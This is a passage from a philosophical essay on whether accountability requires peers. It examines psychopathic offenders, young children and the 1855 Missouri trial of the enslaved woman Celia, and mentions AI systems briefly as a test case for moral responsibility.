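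On this view, blame is a kind of protest, an idea that Pamela Hieronymi, Angela Smith and Talbert have each developed. When a person protests how someone treated her, she rejects the implied claim that it was acceptable to treat her that way. She can do this without expecting the wrongdoer to agree or even understand. People protest against dictators who will never read their placards, partly to affirm to themselves and others that the treatment is wrong. So the families of Harris's victims could properly blame him even if their words meant nothing to him.

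Protest still requires a target whose acts express a judgement about what counts as a reason. Nobody protests against a storm, and protesting against Psychlops would be nearly as odd. Talbert rejects the further condition that the target could have made the *right* judgement. I find his example of the two injurers persuasive as far as resentment goes.

It is less persuasive about sanctions. Holding someone accountable can expose them to harsh treatment, and Watson argued that this raises questions of fairness that don't arise when we merely judge their character. A victim's protest may do the psychopath very little harm. If the community also wants to punish him because it thinks he deserves it, he can fairly ask whether he was ever able to know better.

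David Shoemaker argues that a psychopath may be responsible in some ways but not others. His acts may be attributable to him, and he may be answerable for them, but he may lack the capacity for regard for others. Without that capacity, on Shoemaker's account, he can't express the kind of ill will that accountability concerns. When a fellow inmate asked Harris why he had killed the boys, he said he couldn't have "punks" around who might identify him. His reason is intelligible, but it is dreadful because he gave two lives little weight compared with the risk of arrest.

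### What psychopathic offenders know

Whether actual psychopaths fail to understand moral demands is partly an empirical question. The best-known evidence comes from a task psychologists first used with children. The experimenter describes misbehavior at school, such as talking in class or pulling someone's hair, and asks whether it would be all right if the teacher allowed it. Children as young as three say that talking would then be fine but hair-pulling would still be wrong. They distinguish moral rules from conventional ones, which depend on an authority.

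In 1995 the British psychologist R. J. R. Blair gave a version of this task to ten psychopathic patients in secure hospitals and ten patients who were not psychopathic. The psychopathic group tended not to make the distinction, and treated talking in class like hair-pulling, as wrong whatever anyone said. This was surprising, because people who care nothing for others' pain might be expected to treat hair-pulling like talking in class, as forbidden only because the teacher says so. *Psychopaths and blame* describes one explanation, that people without empathy can't see a victim's suffering as a reason in its own right, so they have no basis for telling the two kinds of rule apart. But a patient who hopes for release also has good reason to sound strict about everything.

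Eyal Aharoni, Walter Sinnott-Armstrong and Kent Kiehl designed a study in 2012 to rule out that strategy. They tested 109 prisoners with varying degrees of psychopathy, along with healthy people outside prison. They told participants that half the acts on a list were moral wrongs and half were conventional ones, and asked them to say which were which. Anyone who called everything a moral wrong would misclassify half the acts. The prisoners' total psychopathy scores did not predict how well they did. Some components of psychopathy helped explain performance, as did IQ, so the study doesn't show that psychopathic traits make no difference.

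The larger sample and the forced choice make the 2012 study better evidence about whether these offenders can recognise a moral rule. The studies also measured somewhat different things. Blair's patients were asked what *they* thought was permissible, so their answers may have mixed their own views with their knowledge of what society expects. Aharoni and colleagues tested mainly that knowledge. A prisoner could score perfectly by knowing how other people classify hair-pulling, without caring about the child being hurt.

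A 2013 review by Jana Schaich Borg and Sinnott-Armstrong found mixed results across many measures of moral judgement. Several studies have separated what people judge acceptable from what they say they would do. In *High levels of psychopathic traits alters moral choice but not moral judgment*, 102 students considered dilemmas in which harming someone would bring about a greater benefit. Those with more psychopathic traits were more willing to say they would do the harm, but no more likely to call it acceptable. This suggests that their judgement was intact but their motivation to follow it was weaker, though students answering a questionnaire are very different from violent offenders. *Rational, emotional, or both?*, a study of criminal offenders, found no meaningful link between total psychopathy scores and moral decisions, but did find links for separate components of the disorder. *Beyond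 Trolleyology* reviews a study of American online workers, which suggests that people high in psychopathy differ both in their own standards and in their understanding of what society considers wrong.

Many psychopathic offenders evidently know what others demand of them, so it would be a mistake to exempt the whole group on the ground that they don't. The experiments leave open whether these offenders also appreciate why anyone would make such demands, which is the ability Watson and Levy think they lack.

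### Failing to understand and refusing

A person can refuse a demand only if he understands it. A tourist who doesn't know to take off his shoes in a temple isn't refusing to do so, but one who has read the sign and walks in with them on is defying the people who put it up. On Watson's original proposal, the second tourist is a proper target of blame, and his defiance can't exempt him.

It can be hard to tell from outside whether someone is unable to see a moral reason or merely fails to see it. Watson doubted this distinction in his early work because he thought nobody could explain why a person with the ability had not used it. Michael Smith, in *Gary Watson*, replies that no further explanation is needed. Someone who has the ability but fails to use it would have succeeded in slightly different circumstances, and someone who lacks it would not. On this view, Harris had the ability if a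 small change, such as picturing his brother in Baker's place, would have stopped him. Daniel Harris testified that Baker pleaded for his life, according to The Seattle Times' *Man Facing Execution Was Born And Raised In Chamber Of Horrors* (1990). That plea is a moral demand about as simple as any, and Robert Harris knew what the boy was asking for and shot him anyway, but this doesn't settle whether he could have seen the plea as a reason to stop.

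There are therefore at least two grades of understanding a demand. At the first, a person knows that others make the demand, what would satisfy it and how they will react if he breaks it. At the second, he also sees why it matters to them, and so sees a reason to comply other than avoiding trouble. The tourist with the sign may have only the first grade of understanding about temples, but he still knows in general that it is bad to hurt people's feelings for no reason, which is part of why his defiance seems blameworthy. The idealised psychopath lacks this general knowledge.

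Both grades of comprehension create problems for the peer argument. If the first is enough, the condition is fairly undemanding, and an AI system that replies sensibly to complaints might seem to meet it. If the second is necessary, comprehension becomes hard to separate from susceptibility, since it is hard to see how someone could recognize another person's pain as a reason and be wholly unmoved by it. Watson's puzzle also returns, because a man could escape accountability by being callous enough. A defender of the stricter condition can reply that the callous man escapes only if he *could not* have seen the reason. This is coherent, but it makes his membership of the moral community depend on a capacity that he may never show in his conduct.

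The Harris case shows that knowing what others demand is different from appreciating why they demand it. Harris almost certainly knew what others demanded of him, which is enough to make his conduct a refusal. If accountability also requires appreciating the reasons for those demands, nobody can say with confidence whether he was accountable.

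## Young children, who are held to account before they are equals

Three-year-old Ines wants the wooden crane that another child, Jakub, is playing with. She pulls, he hangs on, and the crane's arm snaps off. Ines's father kneels down, asks her what happened, points out that Jakub is crying and tells her to say sorry. She says it, looking at the carpet. Nobody in the room thinks she is fully responsible, and Jakub's mother would be appalled if anyone suggested that Ines pay for the crane. But her father is doing more than managing her, which he could have done by carrying her into another room.

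Strawson exempted young children from resentment, but he saw that their parents can't take a purely objective attitude to them. He thought children were increasingly able to hold the full range of moral attitudes and to be proper objects of them, but not yet truly capable of either. Parents therefore have to compromise between the objective attitude and the moral ones, shifting steadily toward the moral ones as what Strawson called "rehearsals" gradually turn into "true performances". Ines's apology is a rehearsal. If Watson is right that a demand makes sense only when its target can understand it, it isn't obvious why her father should make a demand she can only half understand.

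### Blame that looks forward

One answer is that the demand helps produce the understanding. The British philosopher Bernard Williams called this kind of blame "proleptic", meaning that it anticipates something not yet there. He held that people have a reason to do something only if it would serve some motive they already have. Ng (2022) explains in *Blame Without Reasons* that this view is hard to reconcile with ordinary blame. We blame people because we think they had a reason to act differently, but a thoroughly selfish person may have had no motive that gave him one. Williams therefore let blame appeal to proleptic reasons, which the person might come to have.

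Fricker (2016), in *What's the Point of Blame*, describes how this could work. The blamer treats the wrongdoer as if he already recognised the reason he ignored. If the wrongdoer wants more generally to be someone the blamer respects, the blame can sting, and he begins to question what he did and comes a little closer to seeing the reason for himself. Ines may not yet see Jakub's tears as a reason to let go of a crane, but she cares very much what her father thinks of her.

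On Fricker's account, this kind of blame aims at remorse, a painful grasp of the wrong one has done. She contrasts remorse with the regret of someone who neglects a neighbour's dog and is sorry only because the neighbour now won't water his plants. Ines could easily get no further than this kind of regret, having learned that saying "sorry" ends a telling-off. Fricker also warns against blaming too much. People are entitled to take some risks and make their own mistakes, and someone who warns of every danger, as many parents tend to, can say "I told you so" whenever anything goes wrong.

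Victoria McGeer's *Scaffolding Agency* (2018) extends the idea from difficult cases to responsibility in general. It begins with a problem close to Watson's early doubt about people who have an ability but fail to use it. When a fragile glass survives a fall, we attribute its survival to chance. If chance also explains why someone failed to respond to a moral reason, blaming them seems unfair. If laziness explains it, we can ask whether they were able to overcome their laziness, and the problem returns. Adding, as Michael Smith did, that they would have succeeded in slightly different circumstances doesn't help.

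McGeer's solution is to treat the ability as a skill, which comes in degrees and which people develop and maintain with feedback from others. When we tell someone "you could have done otherwise", we are mostly urging them to do better and telling them that they can. On this view, a responsible agent needs only "a susceptibility to the scaffolding power of reactive attitudes", provided that she experiences those attitudes as moral address. If things go well, blame leads to guilt, guilt leads to forgiveness, and being forgiven makes the wrongdoer more confident that she can do better. Or the person blamed may be indignant in turn, and the argument may end with the blamer, even a parent, admitting a mistake.

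McGeer acknowledges that this changes what it means to deserve blame. She asks whether people deserve the feedback they need to become better at responding to reasons, and thinks withholding it would fail to respect them as persons. This is a different question from whether Ines deserves to feel wretched about the crane. The condition is also very easy to meet. If susceptibility is all that matters, Ines already seems to be a responsible agent, and McGeer would have to explain the difference between her and her father as one of degree.

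In *Building Better Beings* (2013), the American philosopher Manuel Vargas argues that a system of praise and blame is justified if it tends over time to make people more responsive to moral considerations. The justification covers the practice as a whole, so a particular reproach can be proper even if it improves nobody. His argument resembles the one Strawson's optimists made, but he insists that blame works by inviting people to reflect on moral considerations, which makes it different from training an animal. He also argues that people's responsiveness depends heavily on their circumstances. A child who shares happily in the morning may bite someone at noon.

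According to Brandenburg (2019), in *Inadequate Agency and Appropriate Anger*, Vargas still reserves deserved blame for people who are sufficiently responsive to moral reasons. That leaves Ines out, although her father's response to her seems entirely proper. Brandenburg distinguishes reproach from blame, so that he can reproach Ines without blaming her. Reproaching someone means telling her that she did something wrong and calling for a response. Blaming her also means claiming that she showed ill will or disregard, which she could do only if she was already able to take the relevant reasons into account.

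Brandenburg's main example is an adult. In a documentary by Louis Theroux about people with severe brain damage, a man called Earl loses a football video game and verbally abuses his mother, who starts to cry. Theroux says that he should apologise. "Why? She doesn't care," says Earl. Theroux looks pointedly at the mother. Earl looks too, then goes over, apologises and hugs her. Brandenburg concedes that Earl may only have wanted Theroux to like him. On her more hopeful interpretation, the reproach made him respond to his mother's distress at that moment, though it probably won't give him a lasting ability to notice it. A reproach may prompt a child to respond in the same way and also help the child develop that lasting ability.

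### What three-year-olds demand of others

Children make demands as well as receiving them. Rakoczy, Warneken and Tomasello (2008) tested this in *The Sources of Normativity* with 24 three-year-olds and 24 two-year-olds from German-speaking homes. An adult showed each child two ways to get a block into the gutter of a Styrofoam board. She pushed it with a small bat, which she called "daxing", and she tipped the board so that the block slid, which she treated as a mistake. A puppet named Max then said he was going to dax, but tipped the board instead. In a control condition, the adult presented both methods as equally good and Max said only that he would show the child something, so it was not a mistake when he tipped the board in the same way.

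Three-year-olds objected in terms of rules ("No! It does not go like this!") significantly more often when Max was making a mistake. Two-year-olds showed no clear difference in objections of this kind. When the researchers also counted plain commands such as "Take the stick!", both ages protested more at the mistake. In another experiment, 24 other three-year-olds learned a game with blocks, and Max then built something with the blocks instead. The children protested much more if he had first said that he would play the game than if he had said that he would rather build. They were holding Max to a rule he had taken on himself, rather than just showing surprise at what he did.

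It is less clear how much this reveals about morality. *Developing an understanding of social norms and games* argues that the rules that define a game aren't social norms, so the experiments provide limited evidence about how children come to understand such norms. The worry is reasonable, since a player who daxes incorrectly by tipping the board doesn't wrong anybody. *Young children's protest* (Brandl, Esken and colleagues, 2015) also examines the limits of what such protests can show. Shyness may have kept some children silent even though they understood, since those who were readier to correct Max during the warm-up also protested more later.

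Schmidt, Rakoczy and Tomasello (2012), in *Young children enforce social norms selectively depending on the violator’s group affiliation*, added harmful actions. They divided 64 three-year-olds into four groups of 16. The adult, the child and Max were all "Daxos" and had matching bracelets. Another puppet, Henri, had a different bracelet and a French accent, and introduced himself as a "Fendi" from far away. In two groups, one of the puppets played a game in a way the adult hadn't shown. In the other two, a puppet destroyed something the adult had just made, for example by tearing up her drawing or popping a balloon she had drawn a flower on.

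In the game, 13 of 16 children protested at least once against Max, but only 6 of 16 against Henri. When the puppet destroyed something, 11 of 16 protested against each. The researchers repeated the game with 32 more children, after removing Henri's accent and the adult's phrase "We do it like this!", and again more children protested against Max (12 of 16) than against Henri (6 of 16). The equal figures for destruction are less certain, because a modest difference could easily go undetected in groups of 16. Children also imposed something like a penalty. When the adult asked which puppet should play with a toy dolphin, most chose Max, but only 7 of 16 chose him after seeing him wreck her things.

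Schmidt and Tomasello (2012), in *Young Children Enforce Social Norms*, attribute this sort of enforcement to children's growing identification with their cultural group, which motivates them to preserve its ways of doing things. That fits Bryson's claim that people assign responsibility to each other to uphold their society. But group identification explains the children's objections in the game better than their objections to the torn drawing. They seemed to make some demands only of group members, but they expected even a stranger from far away not to destroy other people's things. If being a peer means belonging to the same group, three-year-olds object to harm even by people who aren't their peers.

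The children were correcting a puppet, however, and might not have dared to correct a parent. The Association for Psychological Science's *Toddlers Object When People Break the Rules* also raises the old question of when children stop seeing rules as dictates from powerful authorities and start seeing them as a kind of agreement. A child who tells Max off may only be enforcing the rules on the adult's behalf, which would not show that she thinks anyone, including the adult, is answerable to her.

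### Where the law draws the line

Parents can give a child more responsibility gradually, but a criminal court must decide whether to try her. The age of criminal responsibility is 10 in England and Wales and 14 in Germany, and a 2019 Act raised Scotland's from 8 to 12. Denmark lowered its age from 15 to 14 in 2010 and raised it back to 15 in 2012. Danish fourteen-year-olds' ability to understand the law presumably didn't change with each reform, so the age partly reflects a decision about whom to punish.

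That doesn't make the decision arbitrary. Under Germany's Youth Courts Act, someone aged 14 to 17 is criminally responsible only if they were mature enough at the time to see that the act was wrong and to act accordingly. These abilities are close to what R. Jay Wallace called reflective self-control. In England, until 1998, the prosecution had to prove that a child under 14 knew the act was seriously wrong. In 2019 the UN Committee on the Rights of the Child urged states to set the minimum age of criminal responsibility at 14 or higher, partly because the capacity for abstract reasoning is still developing at 12 and 13. Both laws and the committee's reasoning concern what young people can understand and control.

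None of them concerns whether young people are peers of the adults who judge them. In England a ten-year-old can stand trial for a crime, but she can't sit on a jury until she is 18, so she is answerable to the law for eight years before she can take part in judging anyone else. Critics of the low age say that ten-year-olds understand too little. That objection would be much weaker if ten-year-olds understood as much as adults, even if they still couldn't serve on juries. So the age of criminal responsibility publicly separates learners from people who know better, but it doesn't mark when someone becomes an equal.

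### Whether holding responsible needs peers

Ines looks like a counterexample to the claim that only peers hold one another responsible. Her father asks her to account for what she did, though he has far more power than she does. He decides when she eats and sleeps, and he can end any argument by picking her up. Her only comparable way to put pressure on him is to scream in public.

Ines's father wants to know what happened, would accept a good answer, and is trying to get her to see something about Jakub. So a defender of the peer claim can't easily say that he is only training her. A better defence is that the complaint is really Jakub's. The two children are about equal in strength and understanding, and her father is speaking for a boy who is crying too hard to speak for himself. If so, the demand is still between peers. However, this can't explain every case, because her father would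 have told her off in much the same way if she had broken his glasses.

The more common defence is that upbringing aims at equality. Ines's father makes demands of her now so that one day she can answer them properly and make her own. This explains why decent parents expect more each year and start to listen when the child complains that they broke a promise, and why kneeling down and telling a daughter of thirty to say sorry would insult her. It also helps to distinguish upbringing from domination, in which the stronger party doesn't want to hear complaints in return.

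But a demand can be proper even when the person it is addressed to has no prospect of becoming an equal. Suppose Ines has an illness that will kill her before she starts school. Her father would still be right to tell her not to break other children's toys, and to want her to understand why. Likewise, Theroux's reproach was fitting even if Earl never recovers enough to do without such prompts. Eventual equality may justify the practice as a whole, in the way Vargas suggests, even if not everyone included in it can expect to become an equal.

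The peer claim therefore holds only in a weaker form. Perhaps only peers can be fully accountable, in the sense of deserving blame and the sanctions that go with it. But we can also properly make demands of some who aren't peers, and reproach them. This matters for Bryson's argument, because showing that AI systems aren't peers would rule out full accountability for them but leave open whether anyone could properly reproach them.

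### Dogs and parrots

Household animals also live under human rules, but nobody expects them to grow into equals. A dog steals a chop, its owner shouts, and it slinks under the table. Brandenburg, who credits the suggestion to the philosopher Shaun Nichols, thinks anger at a dog probably conveys only a threat or a command to obey. If so, the dog can be highly susceptible to scolding without meeting McGeer's requirement that it take the scolding as moral address.

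Dorna Behdadi is more willing to count dogs as moral agents. In *A Practice-Focused Case for Animal Moral Agency*, Behdadi says that a being is a moral agent if it takes part in a practice of moral responsibility, whereas most people who deny that animals are moral agents do so because animals seem to lack capacities such as conscious reflection. Behdadi draws on research on cognition and social play in dogs and related species. When two dogs play-fight and one bites too hard, the other may yelp and walk off, and the first may come back and play more gently. If this counts as holding one another responsible, dogs are peers to each other even though they will never be peers to their owners.

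The result is awkward for anyone who uses the social view to reserve moral agency for human beings. If they answer that the second dog left because the bite hurt, and that nothing about this was moral, they need something besides participation, most likely a capacity, to explain what makes a practice moral. Behdadi grants that the case is only as strong as the practice-focused approach, which is itself open to question. In *Can Nonhuman Animals Be Moral Agents?*, Simoneau-Gilbert (2025) keeps the capacities, which she groups under knowledge and self-control, but argues against a threshold that a being must cross to count as a moral agent. Without a threshold, no one has to specify the age at which Ines becomes a moral agent.

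Bryson's example of parrots, which take part in the morality of a household but not in law, can support two conclusions. If taking part in a household is enough, the parrot is already a moral agent of a modest kind, and so is Ines. If taking part in law is necessary, neither of them is one yet, and the only difference between them seems to be that Ines will grow up. But the experiments suggest that Ines already differs from the parrot. A parrot may protest loudly about its own treatment, such as being shut out of a room, but three-year-olds objected when a puppet tore up somebody else's drawing, which is an early form of what Strawson called indignation.

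The case of young children shows the role of susceptibility on its own. Ines has little power, limited standing and only a partial grasp of what she did, but her father can properly reproach her because the reproach may help her understand it. The comparison with the dog shows that fear of a raised voice is not enough. Ines may first respond because she wants to please her father, but that wish has to be able to lead her to care about Jakub.

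## Celia, an enslaved woman tried by people who denied her equal standing

Ines can't yet hold her father to account as he does her, but he is raising her so that one day she can. In 1855 a Missouri court tried a young enslaved woman called Celia for murder. She fully understood the court's demands, but no one in authority ever intended to treat her as an equal.

### The killing and the trial

Robert Newsom, a widowed farmer in Callaway County, bought Celia in 1850, when she was fourteen. According to Famous Trials, a collection of case histories by the law professor Douglas Linder, Newsom raped her soon afterwards and continued to do so for five years. He kept her in a brick cabin near his house. By the summer of 1855 she had two children, at least one of them his, and was pregnant again.

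Celia first tried to stop Newsom without violence. She asked his adult daughters to intervene. A neighbour, William Powell, later testified that she had also told the family she would hurt him if he didn't "quit forcing her while she was sick" (transcribed in Teaching Legal History's *State of Missouri v. Celia*). On 23 June, Newsom said he was coming to her cabin that night. She told him not to, and put a heavy stick in the corner. When he came anyway, she struck him twice on the head and killed him. She burned the body in her fireplace, and in the morning she promised his grandson two dozen walnuts for helping to carry out the ashes.

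Powell got Celia to confess by telling her that he had a rope ready if she kept silent and that she could keep her children if she talked. She said she had meant only to hurt Newsom. A grand jury charged her with killing him "deliberately, premeditatedly and of her malice aforethought". She pleaded not guilty but could not testify at her trial. Famous Trials attributes this to a rule that barred all criminal defendants from testifying, while Kathryn Cullen-DuPont, in *State of Missouri v. Celia, a Slave*, cites the general exclusion of black witnesses. The jury therefore heard her story only from people who had questioned her. One of them reported that she had struck Newsom "to keep him from having sexual intercourse with her". Judge William Hall ordered the statement struck from the record.

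Her lead lawyer, John Jameson, was a former congressman who himself owned slaves. He relied on a Missouri statute of 1845, which made it a crime "to take any woman unlawfully against her will" and force her to have sex. Killing a man to prevent this crime could be justified. Jameson asked Hall to tell the jury that "any woman" included enslaved women. Hall refused, and he rejected all nine instructions the defence proposed on her motive or degree of guilt. He told the jurors that Celia "had no right to kill" Newsom for coming into her cabin and talking to her about intercourse "or anything else". According to the historian Melton McLaurin, whom Cullen-DuPont quotes, the law treated the rape of an enslaved woman as a trespass on her owner's property, and an owner could hardly trespass on his own property.

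The jurors were all farmers, and several owned slaves. On 10 October they convicted her of first-degree murder. While she waited in jail, she gave birth to a stillborn child, and the county's bill of costs includes a doctor's attendance at the "delivery of her dead child". Shortly before her scheduled execution, somebody took her out of the jail, apparently to give her appeal time to be heard. The local newspaper, in a report reprinted in Teaching Legal History's *Missouri v. Celia*, wrote that cold and hunger drove her back. According to the Missouri Encyclopedia, she was probably hiding near the farm, hoping to see her children, when Newsom's eldest son caught her. The state's Supreme Court refused to delay the execution any further, and the county hanged her on 21 December.

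Celia clearly understood that killing was prohibited, and she hid the body because she was afraid of hanging. She had told Newsom to stay away and asked his family for help, but the people who later judged her didn't think her demands had given him any duty to stop. The community held her to account for killing Newsom without allowing her to hold him to account for what he had done to her.

The trial was partly a means of control, so one might doubt that it held Celia accountable at all. Famous Trials describes the political pressure on Hall. Armed conflict over slavery was beginning in neighbouring Kansas, and pro-slavery Missourians expected him to make sure that Celia hanged. According to the Missouri Encyclopedia, the legal system protected slaveholders' power while creating the illusion that the law also protected enslaved people. But the charge depended on what Celia had intended, and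 the state would not have needed to prove malice if it had only wanted to get rid of a dangerous possession.

### Punishable, and therefore a person

American lawyers had long known that punishing enslaved people fit poorly with treating them as property. In 1788 James Madison, in *The Federalist 54*, defended the constitutional clause that counted three-fifths of a state's enslaved population when allotting seats in the House of Representatives. He attributed the argument to an imagined southerner, who says the law seems to class a slave with animals because a master can sell him, force him to work and beat him. But the law also protects the slave's life against other people's violence and punishes him for violence against others, so it regards him as "a moral person, not as a mere article of property". Madison called this reasoning "a little strained" in places but said it reconciled him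 to the clause.

The southerner infers that enslaved people are members of society partly because they can be punished. He adds that this mixed character is their true one because the law gives it to them, which is a plainly descriptive reading of moral status. This membership gave enslaved people no vote while giving extra seats to the states that enslaved them. He also asks whether the southern states could fairly be expected to accept a system that treated slaves as men "when burdens were to be imposed" but not when advantages were given out. He meant burdens and advantages to the states, but Celia could have made the same complaint on her own behalf, with much better reason.

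In *State v. Jones* (1820), a Mississippi court drew a more generous conclusion from the same premise. Isaac Jones had killed an enslaved man, and his lawyers argued that this could not be murder. The judge, J. G. Clarke, reasoned that the law punished slaves for murder, which made sense only if they were rational beings. He asked, "Can a mere chattel commit murder", and concluded that killing a slave could also be murder. The court sentenced Jones to hang.

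Clarke therefore argued from accountability to protection. But protecting someone is different from recognising her standing to make demands. A law against cruelty protects a horse, but the horse can't invoke it. Clarke did not challenge the master's right to command an enslaved person's labour, or suggest that a slave could call a master to account. Missouri law was similar. Cullen-DuPont notes that it allowed enslaved people to use deadly force to save their own lives, but Hall would not extend that right to resisting rape.

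### Darwall's argument from the trodden foot

Stephen Darwall's argument in *The Second-Person Standpoint* (2006) would take Clarke's reasoning much further. Suppose a man is standing on your foot. You could tell him that you are in pain. If he cares about pain, he then has a reason to move, but it is the same reason he would have to relieve anybody's pain. Or you could *demand* that he get off, because it is your foot. Darwall calls the reason this gives him "second-personal", because it depends on your authority to make a claim on him. A sergeant who orders her platoon to fall in also gives the soldiers a reason that would not exist without her authority.

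Darwall argues that making a demand commits you to more than you may realise:

1. If you demand something of someone, you claim the authority to demand it.
2. You expect him to comply because of that authority, and not merely out of fear or pity.
3. So you must suppose that he can accept your authority and hold himself to the demand.
4. If he can hold himself to the demand, he can make it of himself, so he shares the authority behind it.
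5. So you are committed to his having equal authority, as a free and rational person, to make demands of you.

The third step explains how a demand differs from force. If the man moves off your foot only because you raised your fist, you have frightened him into moving. To comply with your demand *as a demand*, he has to see that you were entitled to make it. The equality in the last step is equality in the basic authority people have simply as persons, so it is meant to hold despite differences of rank. *Autonomy and the Second Person Within*, Christine Korsgaard's commentary on the book, explains that on this view even commanding a soldier commits the speaker to seeing him as an equal who shares her authority.

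If Darwall is right, the court that tried Celia contradicted itself. It expected her to have refrained from killing because killing was wrong, and not only because she could be hanged for it, so it assumed that she could hold herself to a moral demand. That assumption would commit Hall and the jury to recognising her authority to demand that Newsom leave her alone, even as they condemned her for how she had enforced that demand.

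The weak point is the move from the third step to equality. A soldier can order himself to polish his boots because his sergeant told him to, but that doesn't entitle him to order the sergeant to polish hers. A believer can hold herself to God's commandments without thinking she may command God. Both must be able to recognise an authority and apply its commands to their own conduct, but they can do this without having any authority over others. Celia's judges could have granted that she was able to govern herself by their rules and still denied her any say in them.

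Metapsychology's review of *The Second-Person Standpoint* raises a different doubt. Even if I presuppose that you are free and rational whenever I make a demand of you, it isn't clear that I am therefore bound to treat you that way. I may have presupposed something false, or I may stop making demands. A slaveholder persuaded by Darwall's argument could consistently either free the people he had enslaved or give up moral language and rely on the whip.

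The structure of Darwall's theory makes this difficulty harder to escape. Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *The Second-Person Standpoint* explains that four of the theory's concepts (valid demand, practical authority, second-personal reason and accountability) are defined through one another, and none reduces to anything outside that circle. In the review's example, you have delivered ten guns in exchange for my promise of ten pounds of butter. You can now validly demand the butter, and I am accountable to you for it. The concepts fit together well for two people who already recognise each other's claims, but they give much less help against someone who insists that a whole class of people can make no claims.

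Darwall's defenders have a fairly good reply. The sergeant's authority comes from the army, so she can explain why the soldier doesn't share it. A purely moral demand doesn't depend on rank. If Hall condemned Celia's act as a moral wrong, not only as a breach of Missouri law, he needed an authority that he had simply as a person, and it is hard to see why Celia would lack it. This makes the argument considerably stronger for moral blame than for commands in general. But a slaveholder who believed that God had ranked human beings could say, without contradicting himself, that moral authority comes from rank too, even though he was badly wrong.

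### Was she accountable, and to whom?

If accountability does not require reciprocity, a person can be accountable to people who refuse to hear her complaints. There is a good case for this. Suppose Celia had killed another enslaved woman's child out of spite. White people in Callaway County would still have denied her any standing, but she would have been to blame, and the child's mother could certainly have demanded to know why she did it. On this view, the trial went wrong because Celia had a good answer and the court would not consider it. Jameson's defence also held that she had a good answer, not that she was incapable of responsibility. It resembles Strawson's excuse "They left him no alternative", which only a responsible agent can offer.

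Alternatively, the lack of reciprocity may have made it illegitimate for the court to hold Celia accountable. Even if she had no excuse, one could object that the court was in no position to judge her, because it condemned her for stopping a man from raping her after giving her no lawful way to stop him. This objection challenges the accuser's standing, so it can succeed even when the accused did something wrong.

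These verdicts are compatible, because a person can be accountable for an act without being accountable to everyone who wants to judge it. Celia was plainly a moral agent, and some people could properly have asked her to explain the killing. The court that had her hanged does not seem to have been among them, since it upheld the arrangement that left her defenceless.

Missouri's governor, Mike Parson, pardoned Celia in December 2024, the day before the 169th anniversary of her execution. ABC17 News' *Family members honor Celia Newsom on 169th anniversary of execution* (2024) quotes a descendant, Jerome Turner, who welcomed the governor's willingness to pardon people "for crimes they committed or I guess for being found guilty". Turner's correction matters because a pardon usually releases a guilty person from punishment, and the state is free to grant or refuse it. If Missouri never had the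 standing to condemn Celia, it owed her something closer to an apology.

The case also shows that the peer view needs a more precise account of standing. If peers were only the people whose complaints a community actually recognises, Celia would not have been a moral agent, so the view has to define peers as the people entitled to that recognition. On this definition, Celia was a peer even while Newsom owned her, and her neighbours wronged her by refusing to treat her as one. But a defender of the peer view then has to explain what creates the entitlement. The obvious answer is her ability to understand, give reasons and care about how others treated her, which makes standing depend on capacities again.

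### Blame that keeps people in their place

Another of Celia's descendants, Della Fogle, told ABC17 News that Celia's life ended as it did because "she was not considered a human". The law did deny her much of what it gave free women. However, the philosopher Kate Manne has argued that oppressors often see that their victims are human. In *Down Girl* (2017), she describes misogyny as a system that enforces women's subordination, partly by punishing those who withhold the care, deference or sex that men expect of them. A man can resent a woman as insolent, disloyal or ungrateful only if he thinks she understands what he wanted from her. Recognising her as a person can therefore make it easier for him to use blame to keep her subordinate.

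No record shows what Celia's jurors felt about her, so we can't say how far Manne's account fits them. It fits Hall's instruction well enough. Hall told the jurors that she had no right to kill a man who came to her cabin for sex, and he refused to let them consider the force the man had used for years, so the murder trial also enforced her submission.

This complicates Strawson's contrast between resenting people and managing them, because resentment can itself be a way to manage them. It also limits the practical effect of Darwall's argument. He can say that people who blame in this way are committed to their victims' equality whether or not they realise it, but they can go on blaming for generations without noticing or acting on that commitment. In a community like Celia's, people's blame is therefore good evidence that they think someone can understand a demand, but very poor evidence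 that they regard her as an equal.

### Answering to a manager or a parliament

Accountability between unequals is not always oppressive. Omar drives a delivery van, and his manager asks why he brought six parcels back. He explains that the lift in a tower block was broken. She can accept his explanation or give him a formal warning. He can't give her one when she misses her targets, but few people would think this alone makes her question improper.

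In 2007, the Dutch scholar of public administration Mark Bovens described such relationships with a model of an actor and a forum. The actor must explain and justify its conduct to the forum, which can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. Omar is an actor and his manager is his forum. A minister who has to explain a failed computer system to parliament is also an actor. Parliament may be able to force her out of office, but she can't dismiss its members, because that is up to the voters. The model doesn't require the forum to answer to the actor.

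Theodore Lechterman (2021), in *The Concept of Accountability in AI Ethics and Governance*, helps to explain why this can be acceptable. Following the legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron, he distinguishes two kinds of accountability. "Forensic" accountability is close to moral responsibility and concerns wrongs that anyone might commit, such as a neighbour making too much noise. "Agent" accountability arises when one party delegates tasks or powers to another and then checks the results. Omar is accountable to his manager in this second sense, on the terms of a job he agreed to do. Her authority covers his deliveries but not his marriage, and if she withholds his wages, he can demand them. He keeps a more basic standing even though he is not her equal at work.

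Celia's accountability had no such basis. Nobody had delegated any power to her, she had agreed to nothing, and she could not demand wages. The court did most of what Bovens's forum does, since it heard witnesses, passed judgement and sentenced her to death. But it kept her explanation from the jury, like a manager who sacks Omar and refuses to hear about the lift. The trial was therefore defective even by a standard designed for unequal relationships.

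Satisfying Bovens's model would not have been enough to make Celia's trial legitimate, though. A shopkeeper might have to explain to a gangster why this month's protection money is short. The gangster asks questions, judges the answer and may break a window. This counts as accountability too, unless the shopkeeper's need to explain himself must rest on something better than fear. Lechterman similarly argues that theories of accountability can't establish which standards people should have to meet. An institution can also be thoroughly accountable to the wrong people. Lechterman recounts a finding by the political scientists Ruth Grant and Robert Keohane that the World Bank was remarkably accountable to the governments that authorised it but hardly accountable at all to the people its decisions affected.

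A defender of the peer view can accept all this by saying that Omar and his manager are peers as persons, though not at work. That is probably right, and it fits Darwall's idea of a basic authority that people have whatever their rank. But it weakens the claim about peers. Reciprocity now requires only that someone who can be blamed can also complain and have the complaint count, rather than that each party can do to the other whatever the other can do to it.

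Celia understood what others demanded of her and feared the penalty, but the relationship was not reciprocal, because they denied her the standing to make demands in return. She also had very little power, but this was a separate problem, since a different instruction to the jury could have recognised her standing without giving her more power. Her case shows that a person can be a moral agent in a community that refuses to hear her complaints, and that the community can lose its right to judge her by refusing.

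## The Herald of Free Enterprise and whether a company can answer for itself

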